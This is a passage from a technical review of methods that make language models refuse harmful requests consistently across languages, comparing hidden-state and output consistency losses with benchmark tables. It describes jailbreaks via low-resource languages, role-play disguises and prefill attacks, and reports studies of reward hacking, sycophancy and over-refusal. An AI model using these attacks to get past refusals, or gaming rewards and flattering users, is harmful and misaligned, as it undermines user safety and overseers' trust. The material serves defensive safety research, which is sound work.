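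They explicitly stated the assumption about signs, that vectors from the same clip never form an obtuse angle. They also added two terms that MLC lacks. One is a contrastive loss that keeps the leading directions of different clips apart. The other trains a classifier to tell matching from mismatched material. Without such terms, a model can satisfy the main loss by giving every clip the same vector.

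The MLC loss has the same degenerate solution. It compares "How can I steal a car?" only with its own translations, so it doesn't penalize the model if "How can I sell a car?" ends up on the same line in every language. The trained projection makes this solution even easier to reach. If the constant **b** becomes large enough, every **r** points in roughly the direction of **b**, and the loss falls without any change in the model's hidden states.

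Some evidence suggests that the danger is limited. When Liu and colleagues removed their contrastive term, the share of text queries for which the correct video ranked first fell from 56.0% to 53.6% on one dataset and by less than a point on three others. However, they had started from a model that other researchers had already trained to tell clips apart. For MLC, the English accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was 76.4% before training and 76.3% after, which would be impossible if the model had lost all distinctions between prompts. But a partial collapse, among prompts that merely sound dangerous, would not show up on such an exam.

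### The main experiment

Bu and colleagues took their training data from PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping only pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They translated the prompts into nine languages with GPT-4o and discarded failed or poor translations. This left the 2,835 English preference pairs and 180 test prompts already described. They updated all of the model's weights on eight H100 GPUs. They have published their code and data.

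The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged safe. "DPO" is training on the English pairs alone, and "MLC" is the same training with the new loss.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, DPO + MLC | Gemma-2-9B, untrained | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, DPO + MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 98.4 |
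| Russian | 93.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Japanese | 92.2 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Arabic | 93.9 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 95.0 |
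| Mean | 59.6 | 66.4 | 95.9 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 96.5 |

These are very large effects. In Swahili, adding MLC to English DPO raised Qwen's safe answers from 13 to 167 out of 180. Safety rates also became much more equal across languages. Their variance for Qwen, in units of 0.01, was 13.14 before training, 12.44 after DPO and 0.07 with MLC. The standard deviation therefore fell from 36 percentage points before training to under 3 with MLC. Qwen did worse with MLC than with DPO alone only in Chinese, by three prompts.

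Gemma is a useful second case because it is unsafe in different languages. It was already safe in Swahili and Urdu, and the new loss mainly improved its safety in Pashto and Kurdish. This suggests that the method improves safety in whichever languages lag in a given model, without the developer having to identify them.

Some of Gemma's summary figures are slightly inconsistent with its individual scores. Bu and colleagues report a mean of 96.8 with MLC, but the ten rates average 96.5. They also report a pairwise agreement (PAG) of 0.999, but the English and Pashto rates differ by 3.3 points, so at least 3.3% of prompts must have received different verdicts in those two languages. The same calculation over all 45 language pairs gives a PAG of at most 0.985. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion that agreement rose sharply from 0.74 before training.

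A more serious concern is that part of MLC's rise in Swahili from 6.1% to 92.8% may consist of refusals replacing incoherent text. The model that scored 6.1% had an attack success rate of only 31% on MultiJail, which suggests that many of its answers were neither harmful nor proper refusals. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* found something similar in the newer Qwen3-8B. It counts invalid answers as successful attacks, and by that measure 63.8% of Swahili attacks still succeeded after one version of its training. Only 6.7% of the answers were unsafe, and the other 57.1% were invalid. Replacing incoherent text with refusals is still an improvement, but it prevents less harm than replacing harmful answers would.

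To check that the loss affected the vectors as intended, Bu and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between each pair of languages over 20 test prompts. Only a few pairs were strongly similar in the untrained Qwen model, and this was still the case after English DPO. With MLC, the similarity was high for every pair. They didn't report cosines between different prompts, which would have shown whether the vectors for different prompts had also moved closer together.

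### Comparison with other methods

Bu and colleagues compared MLC with two earlier methods. SDRRL fine-tunes a model on its own English answers and translations of them. MPO trains a model to favour safe responses over unsafe ones by the same margin in every language. On Qwen, SDRRL raised the Swahili safety rate to 64.4% but lowered the English rate from 93.3% to 57.2%, and its mean safety rate over all the languages was 70.3%. MPO reached a mean of 65.5% and left Swahili at 4.4%.

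These comparisons are weak because Bu and colleagues retrained both methods on their own data. On Gemma, the retrained versions of SDRRL and MPO had mean safety rates of 71.9% and 79.0%, below the untrained model's 81.8%. SDRRL also cut Qwen's English MMLU accuracy from 76.4% to 31.6%. If a safety method makes a model less safe and much less capable, the data or settings were probably unsuitable. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that some baselines may do worse than originally reported but maintain that the relative comparison still holds. That doesn't follow if the data suit one method better than another.

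Other papers report better results for the baselines. *MPO* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it outperformed existing methods on Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 without reducing general multilingual ability. The self-distillation paper reran SDRRL and MPO on different training data, and both made its models safer. On Llama-3-8B, SDRRL reduced the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.2% to 12.6%, and MPO reduced it to 11.8%. That paper did not test MLC, so its results don't show which method is best. The comparison between English DPO with and without MLC is much more informative, since only the added loss and its translated prompts differ.

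MLC needs less data than these methods. English DPO used about 0.59 million tokens, and adding the translated prompts brought the total to about 1.8 million. Bu and colleagues put MPO at about 15 million and LDR, a method in which a model improves on its own multilingual answers, at about 64 million. MLC needs less because it doesn't use responses in other languages, and responses are longer than prompts and harder to translate well. It still requires safe and unsafe English responses, which the self-distillation paper counts as a drawback. This is probably a minor drawback for most developers, who need English safety data anyway.

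### New attacks and unseen languages

The 180 test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. MultiJail uses different prompts, so it is a harder test of generalisation. Five of its languages were in the MLC training data (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili) and five were not (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese). The table gives average attack success rates as percentages.

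| | Qwen2.5-7B, trained languages | Qwen, unseen languages | Gemma-2-9B, trained languages | Gemma, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.3 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| DPO + MLC | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The improvement clearly extends beyond the training prompts. It also extends to unseen languages, but the model was already fairly safe in these. Qwen's worst unseen language was Javanese, where 10.2% of attacks succeeded before training, 4.1% after English DPO and 0.3% with MLC. English DPO removed more than half of the successful attacks in the unseen languages. None of these languages started out as unsafe as Swahili or Kurdish on the first test, where the untrained model almost never gave a safe answer. It remains unknown whether MLC can make a model safe in a language that starts that low and has no training prompts.

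Bu and colleagues do not appear to count invalid answers as successful attacks, so these rates are not comparable with those in the self-distillation paper, even for the same model.

### Smaller models and other training methods

Bu and colleagues repeated the first test on two smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives safety rates before training, after English DPO and with MLC added.

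| Model size | Mean over ten languages | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 50.2 → 66.5 → 94.1 | 17.2 → 40.6 → 91.7 |
| 3 billion | 53.7 → 63.7 → 92.5 | 6.7 → 17.8 → 85.6 |
| 7 billion | 59.6 → 66.4 → 95.9 | 6.1 → 7.2 → 92.8 |

Among three models from one family, English safety training alone carried over to Swahili best in the smallest and hardly at all in the largest. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models have to share more of their internal representation between languages, while larger ones have room for language-specific parts. If so, larger models could have a greater need for an explicit alignment loss. But three sizes from one family are weak evidence, and Gemma, the largest model in the experiments, was much safer in Swahili before any training. The smallest model was also slightly less safe in English with MLC (95.6%) than with DPO (98.9%). A loss without a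 fixed anchor permits this kind of drift, though the difference amounts to six prompts.

The loss also worked with safety training that used SFT, or SimPO and ORPO, two preference methods that, unlike DPO, need no frozen copy of the model. MLC made the weak languages safer in every case, but the gains were larger with DPO and SimPO than with SFT and ORPO, which had produced weaker safety to begin with. One would expect this from a loss that only spreads the anchor's behaviour to other languages.

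### How much the details matter

Deriving the loss from singular values is not essential for safety. When Bu and colleagues used the simple cosine penalty instead, averaged over all 45 pairs of languages, the mean safety rate on Qwen was 98.1%, slightly higher than the 95.9% for MLC, and PAG was about the same. They argue for MLC because it does less damage to accuracy in other languages. By contrast, in a small experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues, a cosine loss without negatives barely improved benchmark scores, so a loss can apparently be very effective at transferring refusal even if it transfers knowledge poorly.

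The projection isn't essential either. Applying MLC directly to the hidden states gave a mean safety rate of 98.1%, again with lower multilingual accuracy. Replacing the linear projection with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the hidden state and then reconstructs it, gave only 83.2% overall and 58.9% in Swahili. This may be because a more flexible extractor can do more of the aligning itself, which leaves less for the model to learn.

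The weight λ has a more predictable effect. Safety and agreement rose as λ increased and peaked at about λ = 0.8. As with temperature, the strongest settings reduced multilingual accuracy.

Translation quality hardly affected safety. When Bu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's translations with those of NLLB, an open translation model that ranked lower on an automatic quality measure, the mean safety rate was 96.8%. When they instead damaged 30% of GPT-4o's translated sentences by cutting them short, inserting stray characters or adding unrelated text, the rate was 96.6%, and only multilingual accuracy fell.

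They conclude that safety is a high-level property of meaning and therefore tolerates moderate noise. This would help with languages such as Pashto and Kurdish, for which machine translation is least reliable. Most of the sentences are intact and every prompt has ten versions, so errors in a few translations may average out. But the same result would appear if training had taught the model to refuse low-resource text largely regardless of its content, and a test made up of harmful prompts cannot distinguish these explanations.

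## Making the answers agree: consistency losses on outputs

An output consistency loss compares the model's answers instead of its hidden states. A refusal in English and a refusal in Swahili share hardly any words, so the loss has to compare something other than the wording.

### A classifier with shared labels

For a classifier, this difficulty doesn't arise. A model that labels prompts "harmful" or "harmless" chooses between the same two labels in every language, and a loss can compare the probabilities directly. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*, did this with xTune. Their loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate:

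$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

If *P* is the prediction for an English prompt and *Q* the prediction for its translation, the consistency term is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{sg}(P) \,\|\, Q) + \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{sg}(Q) \,\|\, P)$$

where sg is the stop-gradient, applied to one prediction in each half of the loss. Suppose the classifier gives "How can I steal a car?" a 0.9 probability of being harmful in English and 0.4 in Swahili. The two divergences are 0.55 and 0.75, so the loss is 1.30. If the Swahili probability rises to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.08.

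Like MLC, this loss has no anchor. In the example, its gradient pushes the English score for "harmful" down and the Swahili score up equally hard.

The smaller XLM-R encoder, trained on English examples and their labelled translations, reached 78.8% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the consistency term raised this to 80.5%. But Zheng and colleagues did not apply the term to translations when the task was to mark the words in a passage that answer a question. For that task, the model predicts a probability for each position in the text, and the positions in a sentence and its translation do not correspond. The same mismatch arises with every answer a chatbot writes.

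### Why matching word by word fails

With a chatbot, one could compute the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities at each position in the English answer and those at the same position in the Swahili answer.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "I" as the first word of its English refusal. After the Swahili prompt, it gives 0.9 to "Siwezi" ("I can't") and 0.01 to "I". The term for "I" alone adds 0.9 × log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.05, to the divergence, even though both answers are refusals. The penalty would be just as large if the Swahili answer started with "Kwanza" ("First") and went on to give instructions, so the loss does not distinguish a Swahili refusal from Swahili instructions. The surest way to reduce it is to start the Swahili answer with an English word.

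A usable loss therefore has to compare something that translation doesn't change. Researchers have tried translating the answer before comparing it, comparing only how strongly the model prefers one given answer over another, and having the model score the same Swahili words in two different contexts.

### Consistency as a round trip

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency through translation. A Swahili prompt is translated into English, the model answers in English, and the answer is translated back, which gives a distribution over Swahili answers. The model is consistent on that prompt if this distribution is close to the one it produces when answering the Swahili prompt directly, and if the same holds in the other direction. The definition allows the two distributions to differ in sharpness, because each translation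 step adds some randomness.

Their training objective, penalised consistency optimization (PCO), rewards answers that are probable after the round trip and penalises drift from the starting model. Let ρ be a frozen copy of that model and π the model in training. If translation is exact, the Swahili half of the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{sw}}) \,\|\, \rho(\cdot \mid x_{\text{sw}})\big) - \beta_{\text{sw}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{sw}} \sim \pi}\big[\log \rho(y_{\text{en}} \mid x_{\text{en}})\big]$$

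where *x*ₑₙ and *y*ₑₙ are the English translations of the prompt and answer. The English half has the same form with the languages exchanged and its own strength, βₑₙ. The best possible model multiplies the two original distributions:

$$\pi^{*}(y_{\text{sw}} \mid x_{\text{sw}}) \propto \rho(y_{\text{sw}} \mid x_{\text{sw}})\; \rho(y_{\text{en}} \mid x_{\text{en}})^{\beta_{\text{sw}}}$$

An answer thus needs support in both languages, and β sets how much the other language counts. If the product of the two strengths is 1, raising the Swahili optimum to the power βₑₙ gives the English optimum. All answers then have the same ranking in both languages, though the model may be more confident in one language than in the other.

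Optimising PCO directly is expensive because the model has to generate new answers at every training step. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) avoids this by using the formula for the best model as a target. For each candidate answer, it minimises

$$\big|\, z_\theta(y_{\text{sw}} \mid x_{\text{sw}}) - \log \rho(y_{\text{sw}} \mid x_{\text{sw}}) - \beta_{\text{sw}} \log \rho(y_{\text{en}} \mid x_{\text{en}}) \,\big|$$

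where *z* is the model's score for the whole answer before conversion to a probability. DCO and PCO have the same optimum. DCO is off-policy, which means that it learns from answers collected in advance. It needs parallel prompts with parallel candidate answers, but no labels for which candidate is right. This suits exams with fixed options. For open-ended chat, someone would first have to generate and translate the candidates.

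### Results over 26 languages

Liu and colleagues tested DCO on nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three question-answering datasets that together cover 26 languages. They measured consistency with RankC, a score out of 100 for how similarly a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages.

In one experiment, they trained each model on 12 languages together, using MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam. Consistency rose from 68.6 to 79.2 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 60.9 to 70.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 76.1 to 78.8 for the newer Qwen3-14B. Accuracy outside English rose by 9.6, 7.6 and 1.3 points respectively. DPO on the correct answers, which does need labels, generally gave somewhat larger gains. Running DCO after DPO gave the highest consistency for four of the five models in the main comparison.

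The gains were largest on BMLAMA, a set of short factual statements to complete. When Liu and colleagues aligned English with one other language at a time, consistency on this test rose by 12 to 17 points and non-English accuracy by 12 to 18. Apparently, a model that completes a statement correctly in English can be trained to do so in another language without anyone labeling the correct answer.

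The joint experiment left out Swahili and Yoruba because most of the models scored no better than chance in them, so we can infer little about the hardest cases from the averages. Liu and colleagues did train on each of these languages separately, paired with English.

They also tried PCO itself, but only on English and Chinese. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese and from 89.2% to 90.0% in English. This shows that the objective can work when a model writes out its reasoning, though the test was small and covered only two languages the model already handles well. None of these experiments included harmful requests.

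### When the anchor moves

The formula for the best model shows when a symmetric loss could damage English. Suppose the model can only refuse or give instructions, and it refuses with probability 0.9 in English and 0.3 in Swahili. With both strengths at 1, multiplying the two languages' probabilities for each answer and rescaling gives a refusal probability of 0.79 in both languages, a rise of 0.49 for Swahili and a drop of 0.11 for English.

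Now suppose the Swahili refusal probability is 0.06, about the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B gave safe Swahili answers in Bu and colleagues' test. The combined probability is 0.36, so the model becomes perfectly consistent by learning to comply with most harmful English requests. The odds were 9 to 1 for refusal in English and almost 16 to 1 for compliance in Swahili, so the combined odds favour compliance. Setting βₑₙ to 0.1 and β for Swahili to 10 prevents this. The refusal probability then falls only to 0.87 in English and rises to nearly 1 in Swahili.

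Liu and colleagues tried these settings on MMMLU in English and Swahili. Consistency started at 49.4.

| Setting | βₑₙ | β for Swahili | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy | Consistency after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 1 | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| Swahili as anchor | 10 | 0.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |
| English as anchor | 0.1 | 10 | about 0 | +4.2 | 56.6 |

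The most consistent model was also the worst, so choosing between these settings by consistency alone would mean picking the one that lowered the English score by nearly 12 points. The version with English as anchor is clearly better, and it changed 54% of the Swahili answers but only 19% of the English ones.

In ordinary question answering, a symmetric loss often works because models tend to have lower confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. For Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU, the average entropy of the answer distribution, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.41 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones. The language with the right answer therefore tends to have more influence on the product.

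Some evidence suggests that the same is true of refusal. *MPO* measured the gap between the average log-probabilities per token that models assign to a given safe response and a given unsafe one. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gap was 1.87 in English and 0.20 in Swahili, where 98% of the test attacks succeeded. The model thus scored the two Swahili responses almost equally, and combining its Swahili and English probabilities would usually favour the safe one. But these were translated responses from a dataset, and the model may assign much higher probability to the unsafe answers it writes itself.

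### English, a majority vote or mutual agreement

Different methods move the languages in different directions. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on the same data in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*. Qi is also a co-first author of the DCO paper, so the comparison is not fully independent.

English-pivot alignment treats the English answer as correct. When the answer in another language disagrees, the method translates the English answer and trains the model with DPO to prefer it. CALM instead trains the model to prefer the most common answer across languages. With equal strengths, DCO moves all the languages towards each other. The table shows how training on all the languages of each dataset changes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's consistency (before the slash) and accuracy (after it). XCSQA is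 a multiple-choice test of common sense.

| Method | BMLAMA | MMMLU | XCSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-pivot | +21.0 / +18.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −13.4 |
| Majority vote (CALM) | +2.3 / +2.1 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +0.6 / 0.0 |
| Mutual agreement (DCO) | +15.6 / +15.0 | +8.9 / +2.5 | +10.1 / +5.2 |

DCO was the most dependable method, raising both consistency and accuracy on every dataset for Qwen, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse in this setting. English-pivot alignment worked best on Qwen when the answers were words, as in BMLAMA, and poorly when they were option letters. Qi and colleagues suggest that a preference for "B" over "C" carries too little meaning for the model to learn from. If that is right, this problem matters less for refusals, which are full sentences.

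The majority vote did little because only 39% to 60% of the answers it selected were correct, depending on the model and dataset. Majority voting would be a risky choice for refusal. The untrained Qwen model was much less safe in half of Bu and colleagues' ten languages, so many votes would be close and some would favour compliance. English is a better guide when a developer knows the model refuses reliably in English.

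The comparison also included INCLINE, which trains no weights. It shifts hidden states towards English at inference, using a transformation fitted to parallel text. Qi and colleagues fitted it on BMLAMA and tested it on MMMLU. Aya's consistency rose by 26.5 points and its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about chance. Both changes occurred because the model was choosing the same option letter for nearly every question.

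Even DCO transferred poorly between tasks. Training on BMLAMA barely changed the results on MMMLU. Training on XCSQA, which also uses option letters, raised MMMLU consistency by 4 to 7 points, compared with 7 to 12 for training on MMMLU itself in the same two-language setting. Qi and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly align behaviour on tasks close to the training task. They did not test refusals, but a developer who wants consistent refusals should probably include harmful prompts in the consistency training. Qi and colleagues also found that consistency training had mostly small effects on answers that ought to differ by culture.

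### Output losses tested on refusal

At least two output losses do have direct tests on harmful prompts in several languages. MPO works on the safe-versus-unsafe gap described above. For a safe response *y*⁺ and an unsafe response *y*⁻ in language *t*, the gap is

$$\text{RG}^{t} = \frac{1}{|y^{+}|}\log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^{-}|}\log \pi(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Dividing by the length of each response makes the gap independent of how many tokens a language needs. Training minimises the squared difference between β times this gap and the English gap, which comes from a frozen copy of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English gap is 1.58, so the tokens of the safe response are on average about five times as probable as those of the unsafe one. The Swahili gap is 0.05, a ratio of only 1.05. A further term penalises changes in the hidden states of English prompts to keep English a stable reference.

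This loss needs both the preferred and the rejected response in every language, so the researchers machine-translated 100 preference pairs into six languages, for 700 pairs in total. On MultiJail, MPO cut Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate from 31.9% to 6.0%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs cut it to 14.7%. In Swahili, DPO left the rate almost unchanged at 37.1%, while MPO cut it to 10.8%. Only meaningful refusals counted as safe, so incoherent text could not lower these rates.

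Attack success in English also fell, from 14.6% to 2.2%, even though the loss was meant to leave English unchanged. Transfer from English cannot explain this drop, but a general increase in refusals could, and it may also account for part of the improvement in the other languages.

The other loss comes from *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Its method, Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), makes a token-by-token comparison possible by keeping the answer in one language. Take a harmful prompt in Bengali. The student is the model in training and sees only the Bengali prompt. The teacher is a frozen copy that also sees the English version, along with an instruction *c* to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Both assign probabilities to the same Bengali answer, and the loss compares them at each token:

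$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) can generate the answer. Either way, the method needs translated prompts but no prepared responses, even in English. The full version gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, as often happens at the start of a refusal.

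The researchers trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on ten languages. With the on-policy version, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. It also fell in two languages that were not in the training data, from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. This is much stronger evidence of transfer to unseen languages than Bu and colleagues provide, because Llama was very unsafe in Swahili before training. These figures count invalid answers as successful attacks, so the drop means that the model gave more valid, safe answers. On Qwen3-8B, whose Swahili answers are often invalid, attack success in Swahili was still 67.6% after training.

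The extra weighting was useful but not essential, and without it Llama's average was 3.3%. The teacher's context mattered more. The average was 7.0% when the teacher was given only the English prompt and 8.0% when it was given only the instruction. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal raised the average to 11.6% and cut accuracy on MMMLU from 48.2% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that the student had learned a shortcut from leaked answers rather than the teacher's judgement.

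MSD also provides the best evidence that an anchor for refusal should stay fixed. In one test on Qwen3-8B, training with a frozen teacher lowered attack success on MultiJail from 21.7% to 10.0%. When 5% of the student's weights were mixed into the teacher at each update, attack success rose to 35.5%, which is worse than with no training. With 1% mixing, it was 12.0%.

The ranking of methods is less certain than the large drops in attack success. In the self-distillation experiments on Llama-3-8B, rDPO, a variant of DPO for noisy data, was the best of the older methods and cut average attack success to 6.1%. In *MPO*, the same method on Llama-3.1-8B left the average at 33.3%, slightly higher than before training. The two papers used different training data and slightly different models, and either could have changed the ranking. The general tests in both papers cover knowledge and reasoning,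 and those in *MPO* also cover conversation. None includes a set of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, so the tests could easily miss an increase in over-refusal.

### Training on answers or on activations

No experiment so far compares output and hidden-state losses on multilingual refusal under the same conditions. The closest comparison is in English, and its paired prompts differ in framing rather than language. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired harmful requests with versions that hide the same request in a role-play or a long list of harmless questions.

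In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain request, normally with a refusal. It is then fine-tuned to give the same answer to the disguised version. Copying the answer token by token is harmless here because both prompts are in English. In activation consistency training (ACT), the loss is the squared distance between the hidden states for the two prompts, with those for the plain prompt frozen. The loss covers only the final tokens that the two prompts share.

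The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first column averages two sets of jailbreaks, and the second averages two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Jailbreak success, % | Harmless requests answered, % |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

BCT was far better than ACT at stopping jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, one of the two jailbreak sets, it reduced their success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. BCT also caused more over-refusal, although the harmless sets had only 191 prompts in total and some milder BCT settings reduced helpfulness less. ACT hardly affected responses to harmless requests. The two methods were about equally good at stopping the model from agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

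In a further test on Gemma 3 4B, the distance between hidden states grew during BCT, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Answers can therefore become more alike while hidden states move apart. This counts against the idea that consistent answers require similar representations, but it doesn't show that aligning representations is useless. Translations may behave differently from disguised prompts, because they change every word rather than adding text around a request.

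*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other parts of the network. It added one loss on the states inside each layer's feed-forward block and another on attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The attention loss did best on jailbreaks when averaged over five models, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

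Output training did much better when the problem was in the response. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks, while the internal losses provided almost no training signal because they compare states at shared prompt positions. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the loss based on the type of failure. For translation, this favours losses on outputs or on one vector per prompt, since a prompt and its translation have few matching positions.

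BCT did not always reduce jailbreaks. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, ClearHarm jailbreaks succeeded against Gemma-3-27B 49% of the time before BCT on jailbreak data and 51% afterwards. When they used BCT to train the same model to stay calm after repeated rejection by a user, jailbreak success rose to 87%. They suggest the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

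### Consistency can spread a fault

A consistency loss strengthens whatever behaviour supplies the target. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this by training faults into 108 models and then applying seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The faults included sycophancy (here, agreeing with users' wrong answers), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (broader misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad advice).

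| Fault | Change after ACT, percentage points | Change after BCT, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced the first two faults but made sycophancy worse on average, although the BCT result for sycophancy varied too much between runs to be statistically significant. Africa and Mani argue that faults tend to disappear when they vary from one response to the next, whereas sycophancy is a stable habit. This also explains the apparent conflict with Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Their models usually answered the plain prompts well, while Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on those prompts.

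Ordinary chat models may be less vulnerable. Across the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no average effect in the instruction-tuned versions. Harmful compliance also rose. The average score on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, went from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken refusals, so this increase may not be specific to the consistency methods.

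The study involved no translation, but the same problem could arise across languages. If a model complies with a harmful request in English, an English-anchored loss would teach it to comply in Swahili as well. This is a practical concern for models like Llama-3.3-70B, which in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests complied unsafely more often in English than in translation.

Irpan and colleagues guarded against this by training only on requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised. A multilingual version could keep only the prompts that the model refuses in English. The quality of those refusals matters too. Lemofouet and colleagues describe training open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals were ambiguous, and removing those made the increase smaller.

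## Which layers to align

Researchers disagree about which layer a loss on hidden states should act on. Liu and Niehues apply their contrastive loss in the middle of the network, while Bu and colleagues apply the MLC loss at the last layer by default. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training should be based on one particular intermediate layer, and they got much worse results at the last layer.

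### Finding where translations meet

One way to choose a layer is to measure where an untrained model already represents translations alike. To do this, Liu and Niehues measured retrieval accuracy at each layer for 35 languages, or 1,190 directions, counting English to Swahili and Swahili to English separately. Their measure of closeness divides the cosine between two vectors by their average cosine with their nearest neighbours, so that a vector close to everything is not retrieved for every query.

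In both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval was most accurate in the middle layers. But the average over all directions stayed below 50%, and low-resource languages scored less than half that average. Fine-tuning on slot filling, in English or several languages, hardly changed the pattern. Safety fine-tuning probably wouldn't change it either, since in Bu and colleagues' experiments English DPO left most language pairs dissimilar.

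Retrieval accuracy depends only on which vector is closest. The silhouette score, which Yang and colleagues use, also depends on how much closer it is. Divide the vectors at one layer into groups. For a vector *x*, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette value is

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{\max(a(x),\, b(x))}$$

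This is close to 1 if *x* is much nearer to its own group than to any other, and negative if another group is nearer. The score *S* of a grouping is the average of this value over all the vectors. Doubling every distance leaves *S* unchanged, so layers can be compared even if their hidden states differ in length.

Yang and colleagues compute the score for two groupings of the same vectors. Grouping by meaning puts all translations of a prompt together, and grouping by language puts all prompts in a language together. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most:

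$$L^{s} = \arg\max_{l}\left(S(\mathcal{P}_l^{\text{Sem}}) - S(\mathcal{P}_l^{\text{Lang}})\right)$$

An example set of four prompts contains "How can I steal a car?" and "How can I bake bread?", each in English and Swahili. If prompts in the same language are 1 unit apart at an early layer and all other pairs are 3 units apart, grouping by language gives every vector *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so the score is 0.67. Grouping by meaning gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the average of 1 and 3, so the score is −0.33. The meaning score minus the language score is therefore −1. If each prompt at a middle layer is instead 1 unit from its translation and 3 units from the other prompts, the two scores swap and the difference is +1.

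In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for meaning rises and then falls with depth, while the score for language falls and then rises. The gap between them is widest at layer 14 of 32. The table shows this bottleneck in all seven models Yang and colleagues measured.

| Model | Layers | Bottleneck | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
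| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
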